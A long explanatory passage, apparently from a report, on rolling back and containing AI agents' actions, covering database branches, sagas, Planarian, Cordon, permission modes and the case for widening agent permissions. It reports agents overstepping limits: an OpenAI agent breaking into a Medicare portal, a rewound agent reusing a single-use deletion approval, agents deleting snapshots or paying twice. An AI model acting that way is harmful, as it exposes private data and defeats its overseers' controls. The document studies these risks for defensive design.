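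Neon also describes replacing production with a snapshot of the development branch. It says some of its largest customers do this, including companies whose products generate code. This discards any live changes that the development branch lacks. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour and started its development branch three days ago, the live database would lose 14,400 orders. Neon recommends this method when the database is read-only, or when the owner can discard recent changes or reconcile them separately.

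### Products that merge without a base

BranchBench, by Ang and colleagues, is inconsistent about which other products can merge. Its feature table lists Dolt, Tiger Data and Xata as having full support, but according to its text, only Dolt has first-class merge and comparison operations. The companies' documentation is closer to the text. Xata's documentation rules out merging. Tiger Data's *Fork services* says users can "merge it back", but only explains how to create and delete forks.

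Some newer tools do copy rows back, but without using a base. Fan (2026), in *Stop Letting Agents Write Directly to Production*, presents a `MERGE TABLE` command for seekdb, a database from OceanBase. The web host Netlify lists the rows that differ between a branch and production and lets the user tick the ones to apply, according to Netlify's *Data changes*. Both tools compare only the two current versions, so they can't tell which side changed a row:

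| Since the branch began | Dolt and MatrixOne | seekdb and Netlify |
|---|---|---|
| Marie changed her address on the live site | Keep the new address | Restore the old one if the user chooses the branch's version |
| The live shop erased Marie's record | Leave it erased | Can add it again as a new row |
| The agent deleted a duplicate customer on the branch | Delete it from production | Leave it in production |

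In seekdb, the user chooses what happens when rows differ. `THEIRS` takes the branch's version, which Fan suggests when the agent's version is correct. On a week-old branch of the customer table, `THEIRS` would also undo a week of customers' edits. `FAIL` is safer, but those edits would make it cancel the merge. Either tool works well for a table that nobody edits on the live site while the agent is working, such as a list of delivery countries.

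New rows can also collide. If the last order was number 5,000, the branch and the live shop will both number their next order 5,001. Netlify warns that it can't distinguish these two orders from a single order that somebody edited, so applying the branch's version would overwrite a real customer's order. It recommends long random identifiers (UUIDs) for tables that receive new rows on several branches.

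### Bauplan's all-or-nothing merges

Bauplan runs a data platform where agents build tables for analysis. A typical job might calculate daily sales from orders, then monthly sales from the daily figures. If it failed halfway, managers could see new daily figures beside old monthly ones.

*GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how Bauplan prevents this. It runs each job on a temporary branch and publishes all the new tables in a single merge if the job succeeds. If the job fails, the live tables stay unchanged. *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse* (2026) describes a run on the temporary branch that also includes data tests and any checks the user has written.

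Sheng and colleagues report about ten conflicts per 100,000 merge attempts. Code generates these tables, so a conflict arises only when people or agents change the code at the same time. A shop should expect many more conflicts, because its customers edit rows directly. The figure also excludes any merges that went wrong without a conflict, as in the hospital example.

The team modelled its design in Alloy, a tool that searches for sequences of events that break a rule, and Alloy found such a sequence. A job updates the daily table but fails before updating the monthly one, and Bauplan keeps the job's branch for debugging. Another agent starts a new branch from that one and later merges it into the live tables, which publishes the half-finished update. Banning branches of branches would prevent this, but agents could use them to resume a failed job without recalculating everything, so Sheng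 and colleagues leave the problem open.

The sample code runs the checks on the branch before the merge. If the live tables have changed since the branch was created, nobody has tested those changes together with the branch's changes.

### Keeping drift small

The simplest remedy is to merge sooner. Suppose the shop has 400,000 customers, the agent corrects 40,000 of their addresses, and 200 customers a day change their own. About one in ten of those 200 will also be on the agent's list, causing about 20 conflicts a day. After an hour the shop would have about one conflict, and after a month about 600. The actual numbers would probably be higher, because customers whose address is wrong have more reason to change it.

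Each agent's merge adds to the drift by changing the live database for all the others. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. Merging can often be fast. In tests by Gou and colleagues, MatrixOne merged a million changed rows in 16 seconds.

A longer task needs fresh data from production. Neon's *Reset from parent* describes a command that replaces everything in the branch's database with the latest production data. This deletes the agent's changes without a backup, so the command suits an agent that can recreate them by rerunning a script. With Dolt, the agent can merge the live version into its own branch, keep its work and resolve any conflicts there without affecting customers.

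The structure of the tables changes too. Noach's *Database branching* explains that PlanetScale, another database host, checks two sets of structural changes by applying them in both orders. It reports a conflict if either order fails or the results differ. If two agents each add a column to the end of the customer table, their changes conflict because the column order would depend on which change was applied first. Some programs identify columns by position and would read the wrong one.

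After bringing in the live changes, the agent should run its tests again on the combined data. This would catch the missing doctor if somebody had written a test for that rule. But if a shop takes 200 orders an hour, about 33 new orders will arrive during a ten-minute test run, and the tested data won't include them.

The agent therefore also needs a quick check in the same transaction as its final write. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares several conditions that such a check could use:

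- Nothing in the system has changed. In a busy shop, the agent would almost never be able to commit.
- Nothing the agent read has changed. This would save the hospital, because the agent read that Bob was on call and his row is now different. It would also block the agent if Bob had only changed his phone number.
- The fact the agent relied on is still true, such as "another doctor is on call". This allows harmless changes, but somebody has to state the right condition.

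The second condition requires a complete record of what the agent read. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system called S-Bus, which reconstructs this record from web traffic and missed 74% of the reads in a set of software tasks. A database can record its own queries, so its record should be more complete, but it can't include a figure that the agent read in a file.

Checking only when an agent writes can also miss outdated information. In an experiment from *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026), one agent read a support ticket and passed it on, and another then rewrote the ticket. The first agent wrote nothing, so the system never checked whether its information was out of date. The paper recommends locking data before an agent reads it if a wasted model call would be worse than a missed chance to work together. That may suit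 a ticket that only agents use, but locking Marie's row for an hour would stop her from changing her address.

### Restoring a live database without losing orders

Rolling back the live database raises the same problem in reverse. Suppose an agent's script replaces every customer's phone number with a language at two o'clock, and the shop notices at five. Restoring the database to its two o'clock state would undo the bad change but also remove 600 valid orders placed since then.

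Selective repair leaves the live database running and corrects only the damage. The shop creates a branch from just before two o'clock and copies the old phone numbers into production, but only for customers whose phone field still contains "French" or another language. This keeps the orders and any phone numbers that customers have since corrected.

Bauplan can revert a single table, which is quicker but less precise. Reverting the whole customer table would remove everyone who signed up after two o'clock and leave their orders without a customer.

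Repairing the damaged rows may not be enough if people or programs have already used them. If the agent had instead cut the price of a teapot from £30 to £3, the shop could correct the price quickly, but it would still have to decide whether to honour the orders customers had placed at £3.

If the damage is too widespread to repair this way, the shop can restore the database and then put the valid orders back. Neon keeps the replaced version as a backup branch, so the 600 orders still exist. But the restored database will reuse their numbers for new orders unless the shop moves its order counter past the last number in the backup before reopening.

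Copying the orders back may also bring back some of the damage, such as a courier booking with "French" as the phone number. Replay avoids this by rerunning the customers' requests on the repaired system. PostgreSQL's log isn't suitable for this. It records changes to pages, and later entries depend on earlier ones, so the shop can't leave out the bad update and apply the rest.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes a replay system for an email server. A program between the users and the server records each action, such as delivering or deleting a message. After a fault, the operator rewinds the server to an earlier state, repairs the cause and replays the recorded actions. A message that a faulty filter had deleted could then arrive normally, while the users kept their other work.

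Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the repaired filter blocks a message that somebody read yesterday, the message disappears from their inbox. Brown and Patterson's system could detect differences like this and explain them to the user, which is usually enough for email.

Replay is harder for a shop. Replaying the 600 orders must not charge the cards or send confirmations again, so the shop would have to record the payment company's original responses and reuse them. Some orders might also turn out differently. If the repair corrects the stock from 10 teapots to 3, the replay will reject orders that customers have already paid for, and the shop will have to find more teapots or refund those customers.

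## Planarian: undoing an agent's changes to outside services

A shop that replays its orders after a restore must avoid charging the cards again, because the restore doesn't roll back the payment company's records. An agent that uses outside services can face the same problem at any step. Planarian, a research system from September 2026, partly solves it by restoring the agent's machine and reversing the agent's changes to a remote service that has no built-in undo.

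### Sagas and the output commit problem

Database researchers worked on a related problem in the 1980s. A transaction that runs for hours can lock data that other users need, making them wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of short transactions that each commit separately. If the job fails partway through, the database runs a compensating transaction to undo each finished step, starting with the latest.

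Suppose the shop's agent handles a bulk order by reserving 50 teapots, charging the customer and booking a courier. If the courier booking fails, the saga refunds the customer and then releases the teapots. But other people could see the intermediate state. A second customer may have found the teapots sold out and bought one elsewhere, and a compensating transaction can't recover that lost sale.

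Some outputs can't be taken back. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, gives the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has dispensed. So before a system sends output to the outside world, it has to make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. Researchers call this the output commit problem.

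One common solution is to record a program's inputs and replay them after a crash. This relies on the program producing the same output again, so that its state matches what it sent before the crash. But a language model may write a different request the second time, which matters a great deal for payments.

### A snapshot and a position in a log

Planarian, a system from Guo and colleagues at Imperial College London, the Indian Institute of Science and Microsoft, saves states called statepoints. Each statepoint pairs a snapshot of the files and running processes in the agent's sandbox with a position in a log of the agent's calls to outside services. Planarian can't copy a database that belongs to someone else, so it uses the log to look up the changes the agent has made there since that position and can then reverse each one.

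Planarian keeps this log by putting a proxy between the agent and the service. The agent makes its calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for connecting agents to tools, and the proxy accepts the same calls as the real service. When a call would change data, the proxy checks whether it can reverse that kind of change. If not, it rejects the call. Otherwise it rewrites the call so that the database also saves the information needed to undo the change, runs it, and adds the compensating action to the log. The proxy handles one call at a time, so the log has a definite order.

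To create a statepoint, Planarian waits for calls in progress to finish and blocks new ones. It freezes the sandbox, saves the files and processes, records the log position and then lets the sandbox continue. If any step fails, Planarian doesn't treat the result as a valid statepoint.

### One deleted customer

Suppose the shop's agent is removing duplicate customers. Marie is customer 812, and her daughter, who has the same name and address, is customer 813. Planarian creates a statepoint when the log is at position 17. The agent then makes two calls:

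- Call 18 rewrites Marie's phone number in a standard format.
- Call 19 deletes Marie as a duplicate of her daughter.

It also lists the deletion in a local file, `removed.csv`.

The proxy turns call 19 into a transaction that looks roughly like this:

```
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO before_19 SELECT * FROM customers WHERE id = 812;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 812;
INSERT INTO after_19 VALUES (812);
COMMIT;
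```

The database saves Marie's row, deletes it and records which row the command affected. These steps form a single transaction, so the database completes either all of them or none, and it can't delete the row without keeping a copy. The record of affected rows is more useful when the agent adds a customer, because Planarian needs it to identify which row to delete.

The developer notices the mistake and rolls back to the statepoint:

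1. Planarian stops the sandbox.
2. It reverses call 19 by putting the saved row back. Marie returns, with her phone number in the new format.
3. It reverses call 18, which restores the number as she wrote it.
4. It restores the files, which removes `removed.csv`, and restarts the processes from their saved memory.
5. It gives the agent's harness a note to add to the conversation, saying that a rollback has taken place and what happened on the earlier attempt.

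The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If Planarian tried to reverse call 18 first, it would find no row to correct, and reversing call 19 would then bring Marie back with the reformatted number. Restoring only the sandbox would be worse, because Marie would still be missing from the database and the file that listed her deletion would be gone.

Undoing the changes doesn't roll back the conversation, so the agent remembers the failed attempt and is less likely to delete Marie again.

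### What the tests measured

To measure how much time Planarian adds, Guo and colleagues had an agent work through each task once, recorded its tool calls, and replayed them with and without Planarian. They used recordings because a model acts differently on every run. They also replayed two of the three task sets with ordinary full snapshots.

| Tasks | Number | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
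|---|---|---|---|
| System administration | 9 | 1% | 20% |
| Building and configuring software | 16 | Under 3% | 59% |
| Changing a PostgreSQL database | 50 | 3% | Not tested |

Only the 50 database tasks used the remote undo. Planarian took a snapshot after each request and rolled back both the sandbox and the database. The extra SQL made each request take about 1.3 times as long, but requests were so short that this added less than 0.3% to the total time.

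The other overheads are low mainly because Planarian saves the sandbox while the agent waits for the model's next reply. As with DeltaBox, a faster model would leave less time to do this during the wait. The 3% figure is good evidence that keeping an undo log adds little overhead. The test had no other users, so it doesn't show how well the undo works on a busy database.

The paper's most striking result, a 15-fold improvement in "task quality", comes from one video game, Mario, in which the agent had 100 steps and could return to an earlier statepoint whenever it died. In Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft, the score was 1.4 times as high as without Planarian. A version that took snapshots but couldn't roll back also beat the ordinary agent, so undo doesn't account for the whole gain. Taking snapshots may have helped by changing the game's timing.

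Mario suits this method unusually well because death can send the player back to the start, and the agent can tell immediately that it has failed. An agent that deletes the wrong Marie gets no such signal. The games also didn't test undoing changes to outside services.

### Where the undo stops working

Guo and colleagues built the remote undo only for SQL databases. A calendar or payment service would need its own rules for every operation, and some operations can't be reversed. Planarian's proxy would reject those, so an agent that could reach the outside world only through the proxy couldn't send an order confirmation.

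As with a proxy that hides a token, the sandbox has to block direct connections to the service. Otherwise, Planarian will have no record of changes the agent makes through them.

A more serious limit for the shop is that Planarian assumes nobody else is changing the data that the agent reads or changes. Suppose the agent reformats Marie's phone number at two o'clock and she replaces it with a new one at three. A rollback at four would restore her old number and lose the new one, just as restoring the shop's whole database can lose valid work. The assumption is reasonable for an agent with a database to itself, but if its host offers branches, the agent could use a branch instead of Planarian.

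Forking is more restricted than rollback. Two sandboxes forked from the same statepoint have separate files and processes, but they would both write to the same remote database, and undoing one agent's changes could damage the other's. Planarian therefore doesn't let a forked sandbox use the proxy if the service supports only compensation. A database with its own branches, such as Neon or Dolt, avoids this problem. On an ordinary database, the agent can still try alternatives one after another and roll back between attempts.

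A compensating action can also fail, for example because the service is offline. The system then has to keep retrying or ask an administrator to step in, according to the encyclopedia article *Compensating transaction*.

### Which effects an agent can take back

An external effect is exactly reversible if an undo leaves nothing behind that matters. It is compensable if a new action can make up for it, though with some drawback, and irreversible if the main harm remains whatever anyone does next.

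| Effect | What the shop can do | What remains | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed row in a database that only the agent uses | Restore the saved values | Nothing important | Exactly reversible |
| Card payment | Refund it | Fees, and some days without the money | Compensable |
| Parcel given to a courier | Pay for its return | Postage, delay and perhaps a broken teapot | Compensable |
| Published software package | Withdraw it and release a fixed version | Copies that people have already installed | Compensable at first |
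| Email to a customer | Send a correction | The customer has read the first one | Irreversible |
| Leaked customer list | Warn the customers | Every copy that somebody has made | Irreversible |

The class can change within minutes. A package that nobody has downloaded is easy to withdraw, but once a stranger installs one that contains a password, the password has leaked. A shop can often reserve money on a card and collect it later, and cancelling the reservation is much cheaper than refunding a completed payment. An email is exactly reversible while it's still in the shop's own queue.

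The shop therefore can't rely on one fixed label for each of its agent's tools, because the same email tool can send a test message to the developer or a wrong price to 40,000 customers. Physical actions vary just as much. An agent that unlocks the warehouse door by mistake can lock it again in a second, but that doesn't remove anyone who has walked in.

### The Medicare portal

An agent can cause an irreversible effect without changing any data. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files.

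Restoring the agent's machine to the minute before the breach would have removed any downloaded files from that machine, but not copies elsewhere, and an unauthorised program would still have read them. The restore could also have destroyed evidence, because the agent's files and command history might show what the agent took. Planarian's undo log wouldn't have helped either, because reading a file makes no change to undo.

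After a leak, people can mostly tell those affected, find out what got out and fix the weakness. These steps work better the sooner they start, and OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's criticism of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra too.

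### How a restored agent pays twice

Rolling back an agent can cause harm if it erases the agent's memory of an action without undoing the action. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pays Bob $500 and then asks Bob's service for a receipt. The service sends a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The software running the agent restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, so it pays Bob another $500. If Bob is dishonest, he could keep sending malformed replies to get paid again.

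Payment companies try to prevent this with an idempotency key, a token that lets them recognise a repeated charge. An ordinary program can save its key and resend it after a crash, but a restored agent has lost the key along with its memory of the payment. It generates a new one, so the bank treats the request as a new payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for duplicate keys. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without. The test was small, used only one model, and had the checkpoint just before the payment, where the danger is greatest. But an agent with an unfinished task and no memory of having paid will normally pay, so the result doesn't depend on a subtle weakness in the model.

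The shop can reduce the risk by having its own software, rather than the model, create the key from the order number, as in `charge-order-5001`. A restored agent will then send the same key again. This fails if the agent also creates the order again, because the new order will have a new number. The order therefore has to exist before the checkpoint, in a database that the rollback doesn't change. Payment companies may also discard old keys, so an agent restored after a long time could still cause a second payment.

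Rewinding an agent can restore used permissions in the same way. Suppose a manager gives the agent a single-use approval to delete Alice's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. A server that only checks whether the approval is genuine will accept it again. Reusing the approval worked in both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

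They also collected complaints about 12 agent frameworks, including reports of resent emails in CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n. These complaints are good evidence that agents often repeat external effects, but weaker evidence that rollback is the main cause, because some of the repeats came from ordinary retries or from software that started a task twice.

Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate log of irreversible calls. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. If the recipient and amount matched an earlier payment, the system would give the agent the old receipt and send nothing to the bank. If they differed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. The researchers haven't built this yet, and the model could make mistakes. If the shop really owed Bob two payments of $500, the system might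 not send the second.

Research on rollback for long-running agents is still limited. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of these agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

### LogAct and SagaLLM

After a crash, an agent may not know whether its last action went through. LogAct, a system from Meta, deals with this by recording every action before running it. Separate checking programs then vote on the action, and LogAct records the result once the action has run (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, *LogAct*, 2026).

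If the log contains an approved payment but no result, the payment may or may not have happened. LogAct doesn't automatically run it again. A restarted agent reads the log and checks what happened, for example by asking the payment company whether the charge exists. It then proposes either to finish the job or to compensate for it, and the checking programs vote on this proposal too.

In one test, Balakrishnan and colleagues stopped an agent that was computing checksums, short codes that identify a folder's contents, for about 2,000 folders. A second agent read the log, found that 1,184 folders were done and noticed why the first agent had been slow. It then finished the other 816 in 0.36 seconds without repeating any work. The recovery was fairly easy because the output file showed exactly where the work had stopped. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't guarantee that an agent will restore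 a clean state.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) returns to the 1987 design and prepares each compensating action in advance. In its example, agents book a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. If the hotel in Cologne is full, SagaLLM cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order, and pays any cancellation fees. It then replans the affected part of the trip.

Chang and Geng's experiments don't show how well such cancellations work in practice, because they were run in March 2025 on planning puzzles, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay, with models that are now out of date. A prepared list also covers only actions that somebody foresaw. LogAct's agent can handle a failure that nobody planned for, but it may choose the wrong remedy.

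### Holding effects back with Cordon

It's often better to delay an action that affects an outside service than to try to undo it later. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. The agent edits a private copy of its files, while emails and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the file changes and outgoing actions together. If they pass, it applies the changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

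Checking the whole task can catch problems that no single step reveals. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Reading logs and messaging the team are both normal, but the summary may contain the key. Cordon records which earlier results went into each message, so it can stop this message before anyone sees it.

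Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, in all of which an unprotected agent caused harm. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, prevented the harm in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On ordinary tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

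A crash while Cordon is emptying the outbox can again cause duplicates. Each entry has its own idempotency key, and Cordon resends a message that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, leaving uncertain cases for someone to review. A customer may miss an email as a result, but that is usually better than a second charge. Once a message has gone out, Cordon can only keep a record of it and help with compensation.

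An outbox is least useful when the agent needs a reply before it can continue. The shop's agent can write a confirmation email and leave it in the outbox for an hour, but it can't confirm the order until it knows whether Marie's card payment went through.

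## The proposal to grant agents wider permissions because their actions can be undone

Cordon holds back an agent's emails and payments until it has checked the whole task. The opposite approach is to let the agent act immediately and rely on undo when it makes a mistake. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Approval prompts, which ask the user before an action, cost time, and people stop reading them.
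2. Most of an agent's mistakes are reversible.
3. Reversing them is cheap, and it works.
4. Agents should therefore act first, and people should check the results afterwards.

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument. They observed that the result of running code is often easier to judge than the code is beforehand. A shop owner who can't read a migration can still see whether the customer page looks right. They called checking afterwards "post-facto validation" and designed software to support it. One idea was to copy an email before the agent deleted it.

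Patil and colleagues applied the argument only to actions that can be undone. For others, such as sending an email, they proposed "damage confinement", which means limiting the possible harm in advance. For example, the user might let the agent read email but not send it.

Replit's engineers apply the argument to users who can't program. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez present the company's snapshots as a way to let agents do more without risking the user's data. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Replit's Michele Catasta compared the company's agent to a driverless taxi, whose passengers have no "access to the steering wheel". Users who can't program can't tell whether a database command is dangerous, so asking them to approve it gives little protection.

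Ang and colleagues make the argument in economic terms, with value equal to benefits minus costs. An agent's benefits build up slowly over many successful tasks, but a single failure can cause sudden, enormous damage. If the system limits that damage, the agent can "explore aggressively". Ang and colleagues also require the system to control where data goes.

### Do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of prompts if one command in a hundred were dangerous.

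An experiment in the same report is better evidence. Its 1,053 paid testers worked on code, and once in each session a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a prompt. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. An automatic check, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

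The participants weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner would. Anthropic was also testing its own product. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the participants did, they would still miss more than half.

People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Many of those rejections are probably matters of taste rather than responses to danger, but the figure suggests that it's better to ask people fewer, bigger questions. It doesn't show that the questions should come after the work, because users see a plan before the agent carries it out.

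The first premise is therefore fairly strong. But it supports anything that replaces prompts, and the largest published reductions in prompts didn't come from undo. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, though that figure doesn't measure mistakes. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reaches almost the same conclusion as Replit, but bases it on confinement: "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight."

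*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox let 9,280 of them run without review. A second model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to step in three times instead of 720.

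Anthropic and OpenAI now offer these settings, among others:

| Tool and mode | What runs without asking the user | Who reviews the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Mostly reading | The user |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user |
| Claude Code, auto | Reading and most edits in the project folder | A second model |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Almost everything | Nobody |
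| Codex, default | Actions inside the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | Actions inside the sandbox | A second model |
| Codex, full access | Everything | Nobody |

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal. When Anthropic announced the change in August, a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in bypass mode. Many users had therefore already given their agents wide permissions, whether or not they had a good way to undo the agents' actions.

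### How many actions are irreversible?

The best-known figure for the second premise comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 random tool calls from its public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Sending an email to a customer counted as irreversible.

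Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times before it does anything permanent. An agent that answers customers' complaints would have a very different mix of reversible and permanent actions. Claude also couldn't reliably tell real actions from tests. It judged each call separately, so the count could leave out a series of harmless-looking steps that together did permanent damage.

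The 0.8% is also the share of actions that are irreversible, while the premise is about mistakes. Suppose 8 of every 1,000 actions the shop's agent takes are irreversible. If it gets 1% of all actions wrong, it makes an irreversible mistake about once in 12,500 actions. If it gets 10% of the irreversible actions wrong, it makes one about once in 1,250 actions.

There is some reason to expect mistakes to concentrate in irreversible actions. An agent can test its code, see it fail and try again, but it can't take back an email to 40,000 customers. On the other hand, an agent may be more careful when the stakes are obvious. Of the times Claude Code stopped by itself, 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. The argument depends on the error rate for irreversible actions, which Anthropic's study doesn't measure.

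Existing restrictions also keep the 0.8% figure low. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. An agent without permission to send email can't take that irreversible action, but it could if someone widened its permissions.

Anthropic's August report comes closer to measuring mistakes. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. A reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

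Flagged sessions aren't typical, and the people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The shop could recover deleted rows if its host keeps the database's history. These percentages therefore don't measure the share of mistakes that are irreversible either, but they show that agents can cause unrequested harm in production even when a person approves their actions.

### Permissions that are wider than the undo

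Whether undo works with little overhead depends on what the agent changes. DeltaBox and Planarian added little delay in their tests, but none of the databases in the Columbia group's BranchBench tests finished all the work. This matters much less for a company restoring one branch than for an agent that needs a thousand.

A tool's permissions and its undo feature may cover different actions. In accept-edits mode, Claude Code runs `rm`, `mv` and `sed` in the project folder without asking. Anthropic warns that checkpoints don't cover those commands, so a developer who turns on this mode because they think they can always rewind won't be able to rewind the changes those commands make.

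### A thousand actions in numbers

Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions and gets 1% of them wrong. Each of the 10 mistakes costs £10,000 if nobody can undo it. Undo works 95% of the time, and when it does the mistake costs £10.

- Without undo: 10 × £10,000 = £100,000
- With undo: 9.5 × £10 + 0.5 × £10,000 = £5,095

The numbers are invented, but they show why the argument is attractive. The expected loss falls by about 95%.

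Suppose the shop responds by widening the agent's permissions, and the agent takes 20 times as many actions of the same kind. The expected loss rises to 20 × £5,095 = £101,900, slightly more than it was before the shop had a way to undo actions.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the extra actions also save money. If each action saves the shop £10 of work, 20,000 actions save £200,000. Subtracting the cost of mistakes leaves a gain of £98,100, compared with £4,905 for the original 1,000 actions with undo. On these figures the shop should widen the permissions, even though it will lose more money to mistakes.

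This reply assumes that the extra actions resemble the first ones, which is doubtful. If a shop already lets its agent edit files in a copy, wider permissions would add things like refunds, emails and production migrations, which are harder to undo. If undo worked only 80% of the time for the extra 19,000 actions, the total loss would be about £387,000, nearly twice the value of all the work.

Almost all of the original £5,095 loss comes from the one mistake in twenty that undo fails to reverse. Cutting the cost of a successful undo from £10 to £1 would save less than £90, while raising the success rate from 95% to 99% would reduce the loss to £1,099. For this purpose, what a shop's snapshots leave out matters much more than how fast they are.

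The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. Ang and colleagues argue that people judge automation by its worst outcome, so a better average won't persuade them while a catastrophe remains possible. An undo that works 95% of the time doesn't limit the worst outcome. If one unrecoverable mistake would bankrupt the shop, the shop needs to confine the agent for that action, however good the average is.

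### Late discoveries and deleted snapshots

Undo works only if somebody notices the mistake while the snapshot still exists. Suppose the shop keeps seven days of history and one mistake in ten goes unnoticed for longer than that. Undo then works 85.5% of the time instead of 95%, and the expected loss for 1,000 actions rises from £5,095 to about £14,600.

Keeping snapshots longer helps, but the shop then also keeps data that customers have asked it to erase, and an old snapshot is harder to use because so much valid work has happened since. Patil and colleagues recognised this problem in 2024, warning that late feedback could let further work build on a mistake.

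Closer supervision would also help. Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it could also mean that experienced users set harder tasks. Someone watching an agent can catch a mistake in minutes, which isn't possible when the agent works overnight unattended.

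An agent might also delete its own snapshots, as could have happened with the backups at PocketOS. It could do this without bad intent if, for example, the disk is full, the shop asks it to free some space, and old snapshots are the largest files it finds. The remedy is to keep snapshots under a separate login. The argument for wider permissions doesn't extend to deleting snapshots, shortening their retention or switching them off, because each of these removes the ability to undo.

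### Seat belts and risk compensation

People may take more risks when they feel protected, which researchers call risk compensation. The best-known study of this is the economist Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). In the 1960s, the US government had required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman found signs that drivers had responded by taking more risks, and he concluded that additional deaths outside the cars, such as among pedestrians, had offset the lives saved inside them.

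Other researchers soon disputed this. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed to studies in which the safety features had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the devices' benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985) ran Peltzman's model on richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offsetting.

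According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, a study of airbags and antilock brakes, most earlier tests found some offsetting but used aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers behaved. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers gain more from speed than commuters do, so this is probably an extreme case.

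The car studies make some compensation plausible, but they are weak evidence that it usually cancels the whole benefit. In the shop's example, the benefit would disappear only if the agent took almost 20 times as many equally risky actions.

Two details of the research still apply to agents. The racing drivers responded more strongly when a change made a crash less deadly, and undo similarly makes a mistake less harmful without making it less likely. The extra deaths that Peltzman reported were also among people outside the car. If the shop's owner relaxes because a snapshot protects the database, the harm falls on the customers who get the wrong emails.

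Regulators didn't want drivers to speed up, whereas a shop that follows the proposal deliberately accepts more exposure by letting agents do more. It can therefore at least decide which actions to add.

### Permission graded by reversibility

The alternative is to give the agent wide permissions only for actions that somebody can reliably undo. It could freely edit files in a worktree or change rows in its own database branch. It would need a separate check before it sent an email, paid a refund or changed a production system.

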